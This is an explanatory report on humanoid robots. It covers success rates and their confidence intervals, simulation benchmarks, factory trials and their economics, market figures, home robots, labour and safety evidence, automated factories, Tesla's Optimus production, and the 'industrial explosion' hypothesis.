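Google DeepMind's results for Gemini Robotics 2 cover a wider range of tasks. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists success rates from the company's charts for one version of the model. With one type of hand, the Apollo 2 humanoid picked up objects from a shelf 76.3% of the time, from a table 68.4% and from the floor 45.7%. A pair of arms with two-fingered grippers succeeded 89.6% of the time at precise insertion, 78.9% at assembling sets of tools and 74.2% at general picking and placing.

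The results for Apollo's more complex five-fingered hand ranged from 32% to 92%. All five rates are multiples of 4%, which is consistent with 25 trials per task. Because humanoid.guide doesn't give the number of trials, the intervals below assume 25 for each task.

| Task with the five-fingered hand | Reported success | 95% interval if there were 25 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% | 75% to 98% |
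| Tying a rubbish bag | 44% | 27% to 63% |
| Sealing a ziplock bag | 40% | 23% to 59% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | 36% | 20% to 55% |
| Using a dustpan | 32% | 17% to 52% |

A confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. The simplest version starts from the standard error, which estimates how much a measured rate varies by chance:

standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

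Here *p* is the measured success rate and *n* is the number of trials. For screwing in a bulb, the standard error is √(0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 25), or 0.096. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 19 percentage points, which gives 17% to 55%. The same method gives 81% to 103% for unscrewing a bulb, but a success rate can't exceed 100%. The table therefore uses Wilson's method, a standard correction that works better with small samples and with rates near 0% or 100%.

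There were too few trials to tell whether the robot is better at tying bags or using a dustpan, but it is clearly better at unscrewing bulbs than at any of the other four tasks. Even a robot that fails about one time in eight could succeed in 25 trials out of 25. To show with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99% of the time, testers would need about 300 trials without a failure.

The interval of 52% to 61% from Figure's 420 trials is valid only if the trials are independent. Each home had 14 trials on average, and an awkward bed in one home may cause several failures. If results within a home had a modest correlation of 0.1 (an assumption), the interval would widen to roughly 49% to 64%. Testing in more homes would narrow it faster than running more trials in the same ones.

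Several of the seven questions remain open for Gemini Robotics 2. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* says that the model can complete tasks it has not been trained on, but gives no success rate. Parada acknowledges that the robots need to move faster. humanoid.guide found no independent test results in the release. The company's terms for the accompanying reasoning model are more cautious than its publicity. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to use its robotics models for work where a malfunction could foreseeably lead to death, injury or property damage, which, taken literally, rules out much housework.

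### Simulated scores and shared robots

Running hundreds of trials on a real robot takes weeks, so researchers often compare policies in simulation. One popular benchmark, LIBERO, consists of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. Kadam and Parsa report in their survey that a better training recipe raised the average score of OpenVLA, an open model, from 76.5% to 97.1%. They also review evidence that some models with near-perfect scores fail after small changes to the scene.

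*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) tested models on altered versions of an existing benchmark, changing the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings. Models that had scored above 90% on the original benchmark fell to 0% in some altered versions. Some kept making the same grasping movement after the researchers replaced the target with an unrelated object or turned the instruction into gibberish. They had apparently memorised movements that worked in the original scenes.

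Another benchmark, RoboTwin, has 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, each in a clean and a randomised version. In the August 2026 rankings that *XPolicyLab* (2026) reproduces, FastWAM led on the clean version with 77.8% of trials completed, but it completed only 1.9% on the randomised version. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 came third on the clean version with 70.7% and completed 46.0% on the randomised one, the best result among the top ten. A buyer who looked only at the clean ranking would have chosen the wrong policy for places where things move around.

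Harder benchmarks leave more room for improvement. RoboDojo has 42 simulated tasks that test precision, memory and long sequences, among other things. In August its best policy completed 14.88% of trials, and π0.5 completed 6.91%. The best policy's main score was higher, at 20.23, because that score gives credit for partial progress. π0.5's success rate ranges from about 7% to 71% across these simulated tests, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows which test produced it.

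Software can also distort comparisons. Every policy needs camera images and joint positions in a particular format, and researchers usually write new code to connect each policy to each test. If that code swaps the red and blue parts of an image, the robot may do badly for reasons unrelated to its training. XPolicyLab uses a common format instead, so connecting 42 policies to three tests takes 45 pieces of code, one for each policy and one for each test, rather than 126, one for each pair. Its developers report that connecting a typical policy took two hours instead of more than five, and 30 minutes with a coding agent's help.

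The same connection also works on physical robots, so outsiders can test a policy that its developers submit. RoboArena, which Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues introduced in 2025, spreads these tests across several universities with the same type of robot arm. An evaluator chooses a task and a scene, runs two policies one after the other without knowing which is which, and records which did better. The organisers combine many comparisons into a ranking. Developers can't tune a policy to scenes that evaluators make up on the day, and they don't choose the judges. But a ranking only shows how policies compare, and the best one may still be too unreliable to use, so a buyer also needs success rates for the job in question.

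### Does a smarter model make a better robot?

The best general models now score close to 90% on operating a computer, while Gemini Robotics 2 screws in a light bulb about a third of the time. The two percentages measure different things and can't be compared directly, but they suggest that skill at using a computer doesn't automatically carry over to handling physical objects.

Some researchers have tested the connection by putting a language model in charge of a simple robot. In *Butter-Bench* (2025), the company Andon Labs had models direct a robot vacuum cleaner through the parts of an office errand, such as finding a package of butter and delivering it to someone. The robot had no arms, so dexterity hardly mattered. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40%, while people directing the same robot averaged 95%. The models struggled most with planning movements through space and responding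 to social cues, such as waiting for the person to take the butter. A version of Gemini that Google had trained for robots did worse than the general one. All the models are now several generations old, so the 40% is a poor guide to what current ones can do.

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested whether a language model helps people program a robot. Eight employees without robotics experience formed two teams, and each team tried to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The team that could use Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. With only two teams, differences between the people could explain part of the gap, but a model that programs well could plausibly help with connecting sensors and writing control code.

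Google's later tests of Gemini Robotics ER 2, which is based on the general model Gemini 3.5 Flash, make it easier to distinguish planning ability from movement ability. The model directed a real robot running a VLA, a simulated robot, and a robot teleoperated by a person. Poor robot control affects the teleoperated test much less, because a skilled human carries out the plan. Google reports that the new model beat its predecessor in all three settings. Better general models therefore probably make better planners, at least when the same company adapts them for robots.

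The evidence that web data helps is weaker for the movements themselves. Web data had no significant effect on π0.5's overall success. Figure started Helix 2.5 from random settings and trained it first on Index alone, whereas Helix 02 had started from an existing vision-language model. 华尔街见闻 reports that Helix 2.5 matched an earlier Helix 02 policy on the same task with half as much task data, although the older policy had learned from recordings made in the test location. For these chores, training on recordings of people apparently made up for the missing web knowledge. The chores required little reasoning, though, and Figure didn't test an otherwise identical model that started from a vision-language model.

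Figure also trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, the largest eight times the smallest. The models' error in predicting a robot's next movement fell smoothly with each doubling. The company could forecast the largest model's error from those of the smaller ones, missing by 0.54% of the total improvement. This suggests that more recordings will keep helping for a while. But the error measures how closely a model predicts recorded movements, and Figure has not yet shown that the number of chores robots finish rises as predictably.

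### Hands and the sense of touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, doubts that robots can become dexterous by watching people. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that human skill depends on thousands of touch sensors in the hand, and that video records none of what they sense. He cites an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips struggled to pick up and light a match, although she could see it clearly. He adds that AI learned speech and images from data in formats that engineers had spent decades developing, and that no comparable tradition exists for touch data.

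Helix 2.5 is a partial counterexample. Леви explains in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* that Index consists of video from a phone app and wearable cameras, which don't record touch. A model trained on it folded four unfamiliar towels in 62% of trials, although soft cloth has long been difficult for robots. But gripping a towel twice as hard as necessary does no harm, and the camera can usually see the cloth. The Figure 03 robot also has touch sensors, so the result doesn't show that a robot can work without touch.

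Figure's own account of finer tasks supports Brooks to some extent. Its *Introducing Helix 02* credits touch sensors and palm cameras with letting the robot pick out single pills and dispense exact amounts from a syringe. The Gemini results also fit his argument. The robot succeeded 36% of the time at screwing in a bulb and 92% of the time at unscrewing one. To screw in a bulb, a hand has to line up the thread and sense when it catches, whereas unscrewing starts with the thread already aligned. But fingers also hide the bulb's base from the cameras, so poor visibility could explain part of the difference.

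Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by training two policies for the same hand on the same recordings, one with the touch signals and one without, and testing each a few hundred times on tasks such as fitting bulbs. If palm cameras alone closed most of the gap, Brooks's argument would be much weaker. If only touch closed it, companies that have collected years of video would also need a way to record touch.

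## Putting humanoid robots to work

Weak hands matter less if the buyer picks a task that requires little of them. ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel-hub bearings, started with loading, which means taking metal parts from a container and placing them on a production line. On 15 October 2026, the company and its partner, Leju Robotics, announced that 15 of Leju's Kuavo humanoids were doing this routinely at a plant in Hangzhou. Reporters for Securities Times (*兆丰股份“新同事”*, 2026) and Yicai (*“非人类员工”进汽车零部件工厂打工*, 2026) watched the robots work, but most of the performance figures come from the two companies. ZhaoFeng also gains if other factories buy the robots, because it formed a joint venture with Leju in October 2025 to train them.

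### Choosing the task and the machine

Kong Aixiang, ZhaoFeng's chairman, told Yicai that he chose loading because it was simple. The robots handle more than ten types of part, all with an inner diameter of 80 to 120 millimetres, and put them down in set positions. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* forecasts that wiring, welding, painting and polishing in car plants will stay beyond humanoids for at least another eight years. Eight years is a long forecast for such a fast-moving field, but the list is a reasonable guide to what a buyer should leave out of a first trial.

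A fixed robotic arm can load a part in about 10 seconds, while a Kuavo takes 35 to 40. Over 22 hours the arm could handle 7,920 parts and the humanoid, at 37.5 seconds each, 2,112. The arm could stand idle for 16 of those hours and still match the humanoid, so it is the better choice for a plant that makes one product all year. City News Service explains that small and medium-sized manufacturers often switch products, and that people still do most of the loading because a conventional arm can't simply resume work after a tooling change. The case for a humanoid depends on how much engineering work it saves at each changeover, and neither company has published that figure.

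Some humanoid robots have wheels instead of legs. AgiBot's A2-W has two arms on a wheeled base, so it stays upright when its motors stop, whereas a legged robot falls over. In July 2025 an A2-W carried more than 800 boxes, or at least one every 13.5 seconds, without a mistake during a three-hour livestream from the car-parts maker Fulin, according to China Securities Journal's *人形机器人“进厂打工”记* (2025). A month later AgiBot announced that Fulin had bought nearly 100 of the robots for tens of millions of yuan, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025). On a flat floor, legs add cost and another way to fail, but they are worth paying for where the robot has to climb steps or squeeze through spaces too narrow for a wheeled base.

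### The trial

Kong had expected to unpack the robots, charge them and plug them in, like phones. At first they fell over and couldn't hold the parts. Engineers put them through about 15,000 grasping trials, adjusting the force of the grip and the software each time. If each trial had taken as long as a full loading cycle, the trials would have taken about 156 robot-hours, for one kind of grip on one family of parts.

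Leju's chief executive, Chang Lin, told Yicai that a general model trained on many kinds of data may succeed only 30% to 40% of the time. Developers usually then train it on thousands of hours of recordings from real robots in a training centre, and a few hundred more hours on the particular job bring it to about 95%. To improve further, he says, it needs recordings from the production line itself, with its oil stains, changing light and people walking past. A buyer who sees 95% in the seller's demonstration hall should therefore expect less on the first day in the factory, and should ask who will pay for the months of extra training.

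Those months may shrink with each additional robot. Leju's engineers divided loading into more than 30 basic modules that they can recombine without writing low-level code, and they say this cut the time to develop a new skill from months to weeks. AgiBot says its first workstation on a tablet-computer line at Longcheer in Nanchang took about four months to set up, while later copies took one to two weeks (China Daily, *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'*, 2026). Eight robots then worked there from 23 to 28 June, and AgiBot claims they were 100% successful at telling good products from bad. Six days is a short trial, and the percentage is hard to interpret without the number of products.

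### Keeping pace with the line

A skilled worker at ZhaoFeng loads a part in about 15 seconds. A robot is slower but can work longer each day, so the comparison depends on how many hours each works. The table assumes that the robot is available for 22 hours a day and the person for 7.5, and that the robot loses 10% of its time to charging faults, repairs and waiting. The 2% figure for failed cycles comes from the companies' reported success rate of 98%.

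| | Parts a day |
|---|---|
| Robot, 22 hours at 37.5 seconds | 2,112 |
| After 2% failed cycles | 2,070 |
| After 10% downtime as well | 1,863 |
| Person, one shift of 7.5 hours at 15 seconds | 1,800 |
| Robot at 15 seconds, with the same losses | 4,657 |

On these assumptions, a robot does slightly more work in a day than one person does in a shift. It does less if it loses more than 13% of its day, or just under three hours. The line must also be able to run at the robot's pace. If the next machine needs a part every 15 seconds, a single Kuavo supplies only 40% of them, and the machine has to wait. In a plant that already runs three shifts, workers supply 5,400 parts a day, so one robot would replace about a third of their output.

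The robots have also worked far less than 22 hours a day. By October they had run for about 1,000 hours and helped to produce more than 60,000 parts. At the table's theoretical rate, 15 robots would handle 60,000 parts in less than two days. If the 1,000 hours are a total for all 15, which is the more natural reading, each robot had worked for about 67 hours and the fleet loaded 60 parts per robot-hour, compared with a possible 96. The companies' estimate that the fleet produces over 40,000 recordings a month supports this reading. Assuming one recording per cycle, that is about 28 hours of work per robot per month.

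City News Service describes these totals as the result of a year in operation, but much of that year went into development. Securities Times reports just over two months of continuous running without a fault. ZhaoFeng's record is good evidence that a humanoid can do the job, though only weak evidence that it can work all day.

Kong wants to cut the cycle to 15 seconds within a year, perhaps within six months. The company also hopes to have robots adjust more than 20 workstations outside working hours, a job that now takes engineers two to three hours of production time when the line changes over. An engineer on the shop floor suggested the idea, which may prove more valuable than faster loading because the robots could take all night to do the work.

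### People near the robot

Kuavo's safety software checks for dropped parts, collisions and excessive speed. Collision detection limits harm only after contact has begun, so it protects workers less well than keeping them away from the robot. Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm agreed in February 2026 to take seven of Agility Robotics' Digit humanoids, which handle containers of parts in an area separated from workers.

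Keeping a heavy two-legged robot away from people is safer, but it removes part of the reason for buying a humanoid, which is supposed to fit into a workplace built for people, without fences. If the robot needs its own fenced area, a fixed arm or a wheeled robot could often use the same space. Buyers should decide before the trial whether the robot will work behind a barrier or among people, because good performance behind a barrier doesn't show that it can work safely in an aisle.

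### Failures, repairs and payback

"Without a fault" and a 98% success rate can both be true only if they refer to different things. At that rate, the robots must have failed about 1,200 times while loading 60,000 parts. The fault-free months were presumably months without breakdowns, even if the robots missed or dropped parts that somebody had to pick up.

Such small failures take up a lot of workers' time in a large fleet. One robot working 22 hours would fail about 42 times a day. If a worker needs two minutes to fix each failure (an assumption), 15 robots would need 21 hours of workers' time a day, or nearly three people's shifts. Raising the success rate to 99.5% would cut this to a little over five hours. A trial log should therefore record every time a person touches the robot, how long it took and whether the line stopped, with repairs listed separately.

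Kong expects the robots to pay for themselves in three to four years, but only if they reach 15 seconds a cycle. Leju sold 577 Kuavos in 2025 for 177.8 million yuan, or about 308,000 yuan ($43,000) each, according to Orient Securities' listing letter for Leju (2026). To recover that price in three to four years, each robot would have to save between 77,000 and 103,000 yuan a year after maintenance and supervision costs. It would also have to run for about 23,000 hours, assuming three and a half years of work at 22 hours a day and 300 days a year. The average robot at ZhaoFeng has completed 67 hours. Motors, gears and fingers may wear out long before 23,000 hours, but the record so far is too short to tell.

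Figure's account of its work for BMW is one of the few that cover a longer run. The company reported in November 2025 that its Figure 02 humanoids had spent 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, lifting sheet-metal parts into a welding fixture. They loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or roughly 72 an hour, against a target of three parts every 84 seconds, or about 129 an hour. BMW gave the same totals for parts and hours in a February 2026 press release. Figure also said that the forearm was the most frequent hardware failure and that it had redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model. This account of the failures is Figure's own, but buyers can still use it to identify a weak part.

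### Expanding or stopping

The largest announced orders have yet to be filled. The British company Humanoid plans to place 1,000 to 2,000 robots in the factories of the German supplier Schaeffler by 2032. Reuters' *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants* puts the first phase between December 2026 and June 2027, with box handling at one German site and tests of near-full-scale work at another. The companies did not disclose the contract's value. Schaeffler also stands to sell Humanoid at least a million actuators, the parts that move a robot's joints, over five years. Assuming 30 actuators per robot, a million would be enough for about 33,000 robots, so Schaeffler has far more to gain as a supplier than as a user.

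The warehouse operator GXO has been clearer about what would make it stop. It has worked since 2024 with Apptronik, which makes the Apollo humanoid, and the two will begin further trials in working warehouses in 2027. If those succeed, GXO could take up to 1,000 robots over four years, starting in North America late in 2027, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The companies will judge each use separately against agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations. GXO will pay for the robots as a service, which usually leaves more of the risk of breakdown with the maker.

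Other buyers can copy this arrangement by setting performance thresholds before the first robot arrives. For a loading job like ZhaoFeng's, an illustrative contract might require 99.5% success, fewer than ten interventions per robot per day and 90% availability over three months, all measured by the buyer. A company that sets its thresholds after a year's work will be tempted to choose ones that the robot has already met.

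### How many there are, and who buys them

Estimates for 2025 are fairly close. 中国电子报 (2026) put worldwide shipments at about 17,000, and the research firm Counterpoint counted about 16,000 installed. Estimates for the first half of 2026 range from just over 19,000 (Forbes) to 36,000 (Frost & Sullivan, cited in 世界新聞網's *中國人形機器人上半年出貨逾1.9萬台 占全球78%*, 2026). *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) reports more than 22,000, and the market researcher IDC counts nearly 25,000, up 432% from a year earlier (IT之家, *IDC：今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近 2.5 万台同比增长 432.1%*, 2026).

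Frost & Sullivan's count is probably higher because it includes many more small, cheap models. Its revenue total of $540 million comes to $15,000 per robot, while IDC's $740 million comes to about $29,600. Including small models can change a company's count considerably. In 2025, Leju sold 577 full-size humanoids and 3,988 units of Aelos, a small humanoid that schools use to teach programming.

China's share also depends on whether robots are counted by destination or by manufacturer. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) counts them by destination. Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* (2026) reports that Chinese companies made more than 95% of the robots shipped, and that the company Figure shipped only dozens.

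IDC found that research and education, performances and displays, and government centres that record training data took 69% of humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, down from 83.8% in 2025. That leaves about 7,700 for factories, shops, warehouses, tourism and homes. TMTPost's *Tencent-backed Leju Robot Files for an IPO in Shenzhen* reports that industry accounted for 3.88% of Leju's Kuavo revenue in 2025 and data collection for 45%. At the average price, the industrial share is about 22 robots. Leju's largest group of customers was buying robots to collect training data, and that demand will last only if the data eventually leads to robots that factories want.

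Forecasts deserve caution for the same reason. In July, AgiBot expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026. On 24 September it delivered the 20,000th robot it had ever made, according to City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors*. To reach even the lower figure, it would have to deliver at least 20,000 more in the last 14 weeks of the year. The previous 5,000 took about three months.

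### Robots in the home

A robot in a home does not have to keep up with a production line, but no engineer is there to pick up what it drops. Most humanoids that people are buying for their homes are small, inexpensive models for teaching children and keeping people company. Makers in China began selling these online in 2026. The robots talk and move about but do little housework. Full-size robots that do chores are at an earlier stage. Figure's latest model finished 56% of its chores in unfamiliar homes, and Yeniçağ lists 1X, which makes the $20,000 NEO, among the companies still focused on development rather than large-scale shipments.

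1X uses human operators for tasks that its NEO robot can't do alone. When Joanna Stern tried NEO for the Wall Street Journal in October 2025, a 1X employee wearing a headset controlled it in every task. The robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from a nearby fridge, and five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. Stern tested a prototype, and later versions probably do more on their own. Buyers should still ask what the robot does when no operator is available.

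Remote help means a stranger can see into the house through the robot's cameras. 1X said at the time that operators would connect only with the owner's approval, that software could blur people, and that owners could mark rooms as off limits. These measures reduce the exposure but don't remove it, because an operator has to see what is in a bedroom to tidy it. The recordings are also valuable to the company as training data. An owner may have consented to all of this, but guests, children and cleaners usually have not.

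The operator's wages give 1X a reason to want more recordings. The company offered NEO for $499 a month as an alternative to buying it. If a customer needed an hour of remote help a day and the operator earned $15 an hour, that help would cost about $450 a month, nearly the whole fee. The business works only if the robot soon needs much less help, and recordings of operators helping it in customers' homes can help reduce that need.

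### Jobs and injuries

Humanoids have not yet replaced factory workers on a large scale, as Yicai points out. Even if each of the roughly 7,700 robots outside research, display and data collection had taken one job, the loss would be too small to show up in any national statistic. But they have changed the work of the people beside them. At ZhaoFeng, workers can call for material with a single command that starts several robots at once. At Fulin, workers used to carry boxes weighing 5 to 30 kilograms all day, and a project leader there says the A2-W has taken over much of that work.

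The better evidence on jobs comes from older industrial robots. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compared American regions and found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth and colleagues, 2021) found that in Germany, new jobs in services made up for those lost in manufacturing. The effect seems to depend on what other jobs a region offers. Neither result transfers directly to humanoids, which are slower than the robot arms in these studies but could do jobs that the arms never did.

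Humanoid robots have not worked long enough to establish an injury rate. Suppose a factory would accept one injury per 100,000 robot-hours. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot meets this standard would take about 300,000 hours without an injury, 300 times ZhaoFeng's total. Conventional robots occasionally kill people. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths between 1992 and 2017, most of them involving fixed machines. A humanoid that carries boxes could also prevent injuries, since lifting is a common cause of back trouble, so a fair count would include the injuries it prevents as well as those it causes.

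The most serious public allegation about humanoids comes from Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety. In November 2025 he sued the company in federal court in California, claiming that it had fired him for raising safety concerns. He alleged that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure said that it had fired him for poor performance and called his claims false. Without waiting for a court to rule on the claims, a buyer can ask any maker how hard its robot can hit, who measured it, and whether the person responsible for safety has the authority to delay a delivery.

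## Running factories with few people, and using robots to build robots

In an automated factory, machines do most of the production work and carry parts between stations, while software schedules both. In a "lights-out" plant, nobody works on the factory floor, so it can stay dark. Few plants run entirely this way. More often, one department, such as metal cutting, runs unattended overnight, and workers remove the finished parts and refill the machines in the morning.

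### The work that people still do

Changeovers need people because a new product means new grippers, fixtures and settings. At ZhaoFeng, the bearing maker, a changeover takes engineers two to three hours. Maintenance includes routine work, such as replacing worn tools, and unplanned repairs. Fault-finding is even harder to automate. A machine can detect that a screw has not reached the right tightness, but the cause may be a worn bit, a damaged thread or a bad batch from a supplier, and finding it may mean tracing the problem back through much of the plant.

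Flexible parts such as cables, seals and fabric are difficult for robots to handle because they change shape when a gripper touches them. On an earnings call in May 2018, Elon Musk described a complicated camera-guided machine that was supposed to lay fibreglass mats on the Model 3's battery pack. It worked badly because machines are poor at picking up fluffy material. Tesla's engineers then found that the car was no noisier without the mats and stopped using them. Robots have since become better at handling cloth, but Figure's latest humanoid still needs more than a minute to fold a towel.

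### The shaver factory with nine workers

Philips makes electric shavers in Drachten, in the Netherlands, at a plant often listed as a lights-out factory. Robots there outnumbered the nine production workers by more than 14 to one, according to McKinsey's *Human + machine* (Chui and colleagues, 2017). *Skilled Work, Without the Worker*, John Markoff's 2012 article in the New York Times, described 128 robot arms that used cameras. One bent connector wires into shape and threaded them into tiny holes. The arms ran for three shifts a day all year, and they moved so fast that Philips kept them behind glass to protect the staff.

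Markoff also reported several dozen workers per shift, about a tenth as many as at a sister plant in China where people assembled shavers by hand. The nine were probably the people who checked quality at the end of the line, while Markoff's figure covered the whole factory. Filling one position around the clock all year takes about five full-time employees, so if "several dozen" means 40, the factory needed about 200 people. That is still a very large saving in labour, but the factory was far from unstaffed. Buyers and governments comparing such plants should ask for the paid human hours per product, including those of contractors, technicians and inspectors.

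### Five million robots

The world had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). At that rate, the stock would double in about eight years. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots during the year, 59% of them in China, and the federation expects them to install 806,000 in 2029. Since the stock grew by only about 410,000, nearly a third of the new robots offset those that the federation counts as retired.

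Robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, makes it possible to compare countries of different sizes. The figures below come from the International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026), except those in the last column, which are calculated from the others.

| | Robots per 10,000 employees | Employees per robot |
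|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,066 | 9 |
| Singapore | 873 | 11 |
| Germany | 469 | 21 |
| Japan | 452 | 22 |
| United States | 323 | 31 |
| China | 193 | 52 |
| World | 152 | 66 |

Even the most automated country has nine manufacturing employees for every robot. Countries' rankings by robot density also depend heavily on how statisticians count employees. In 2024 the International Federation of Robotics ranked China third in the world, with 470 robots per 10,000 employees. The federation's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* (2026) gives a figure of 166 for the following year, after China revised its employment data. The same release gives South Korea 1,220, so South Korea's density apparently fell by 13% in a year in which it installed 30,000 robots. A change in the data is a more likely explanation than the scrapping of a large number of robots.

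### Robots in robot factories

The Japanese company FANUC has used robots to build industrial robots in a lights-out factory since 2001. Null and Caulfield (2003) reported in *Fade to Black* that the factory made about 50 robots a day and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days. Chui and colleagues later put its staff at four workers per shift. But FANUC has also depended on outside suppliers for parts such as precision gears, and people still design the robots and repair the machines that make them, so production relies on many more people than the four on shift.

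UBTech's new plant in Liuzhou, in southern China, uses some of the same methods to build humanoids. Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026) describes the process. UBTech's own wheeled Cruzr robots unload pallets, pick parts and refill bins, alongside driverless carts and forklifts. The parts travel between workstations on carts that dock by themselves. Automated stations drive more than 2,000 screws and other fasteners into each robot and record how tight each one is. The finished robot spends over four hours exercising its joints, walking and carrying loads, then goes through a tunnel of inspection cameras.

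UBTech claims a capacity of more than 10,000 robots a year and a rate of about one every ten minutes. The two figures are consistent if the plant works a single shift, since 10,000 robots at that rate take 1,667 hours. However, the ten-minute rate comes mainly from a simulation, and jammed fasteners alone could disrupt it. Assuming one fastener in 10,000 jams, somebody would have to deal with a jam about every 50 minutes. The plant opened only on 12 September, and Le Fil Robotique gives neither a staffing figure nor a named customer.

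### Tesla's line in Fremont

Tesla began making its Optimus humanoid in Fremont, California, in October 2026, in the space where it used to build the Model S and Model X. In a letter to shareholders, Tesla called them "the first production-quality bots that we have manufactured", according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. Tesla designed the line for a million robots a year, which matches Musk's target of 20,000 a week. He said reaching that rate would take at least a year, perhaps a little more, and that deliveries to other companies should start towards the end of 2027 (Tesla Mag's *Optimus* (2026) lists these statements by date). In December he put large-scale production at around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026).

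Tesla has not published the number of robots it has made. Infobae (2026) notes that the company's table of factories lists Fremont as in the early stages of increasing production and the larger Texas plant as under construction. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) relays a press report that Tesla was already building several hundred a week in September, before it started making the robots it calls production-quality. If the true figure was 300, Tesla has to raise output 67-fold by the end of 2027, which means doubling it about six times, or once every ten weeks. A new factory can grow that fast from a low base, but only if its suppliers do too.

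### What holds production back

Tesla's managers call the hand the hardest part of Optimus to design, and Lambert reported that hands were breaking. A hand has to fit many small motors, gears or tendons into a space where a car would have one large component, and survive being knocked against things all day.

Each joint outside the hands needs an actuator, and Tesla's 2022 design had 28 of these. Building 20,000 robots a week would therefore require 560,000 actuators a week. An electric-car maker can buy wheels and windscreens from established suppliers, but Musk told investors on Tesla's second-quarter call that Optimus had no supply chain and that Tesla had to create one or make the parts itself. He expects Optimus to be the hardest to scale of any product Tesla has made. In September Tesla approved Tuopu, Joyson and Sanhua as suppliers for mass production.

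Compact motors generally use strong magnets that contain rare-earth metals. China made 94% of these magnets in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for some of them, and Musk said that the restriction had affected Optimus. For now, a refused licence is a bigger danger to Tesla than a shortage of ore. If each robot needs 3 kilograms of magnets and the world makes 250,000 tonnes a year, a million robots would take about 1% of a year's supply. Musk's long-term aim for the Texas plant, 10 million robots a year, would take 12%.

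A robot also has to last. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) reports that Musk admitted engineers still need to improve the design before Optimus can work for long periods without frequent repairs. He expects them to finish by the end of 2027, about when deliveries are due to begin. That would leave little time to test how well the finished design lasts.

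Tesla collects driving data from millions of customers' cars, but it has no comparable fleet of Optimus robots. It therefore plans an "Optimus Academy", where 10,000 to 20,000 robots will practise tasks and supply training data. If 10,000 robots practised for 20 hours a day, they would record 200,000 hours of data daily, 20 times the total robot data used to train Physical Intelligence's first model. Variety matters more than hours, so Tesla will have to keep changing the tasks and surroundings. The first robots off the line will go to the academy, so early production figures, once published, will be a poor measure of demand.

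### The argument for an industrial explosion

A factory that makes a million robots a year might use some of them to build the next factory. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note they describe as rough, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) explore in several steps where this could lead. They expect AI to automate thinking work before physical work, because data on physical tasks are expensive to collect and real-world obstacles slow automation.

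At first, AI directs human workers. They wear phones or other sensors so that an AI system can watch what they do, advise each of them and coordinate whole projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this makes individual workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and that the manual workforce doubles as people who have lost office jobs join it. Multiplying these gains and rounding gives about ten times today's physical output. This is generous, because a worker who loads a machine twice as fast produces nothing extra if the machine is already running at full speed.

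Robots then gradually take over the physical work until they can do all of it, including making more robots. The network of mines, factories and machines has to be able to reproduce itself without human labour, but no single robot has to copy itself. Once the network can do this, growth in the number of robots speeds up robot production.

Production also becomes cheaper with experience. Based on other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the stock of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. In the last stage, very small machines build things from the atomic scale up. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, which Davidson and Hadshar take as evidence that complex machines could eventually double in days or weeks. But animals grow by eating food that other organisms have made, while a robot population would have to refine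 its own metals.

Davidson and Hadshar base their estimate of the initial speed on two calculations. American manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so if all of its output were new equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less. The second calculation assumes a $100,000 robot that does the work of six people earning $40,000 each, because it works day and night and better than the average worker. It would pay for itself in five months. Adding the cost of new factories lengthens this to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour shortens it to about one. Davidson and Hadshar settle on roughly a year in the main text, though their appendix ends with "a few years". No humanoid yet comes close to doing the work of six people, and ZhaoFeng's robots each take more than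 twice as long as a person to load a part.

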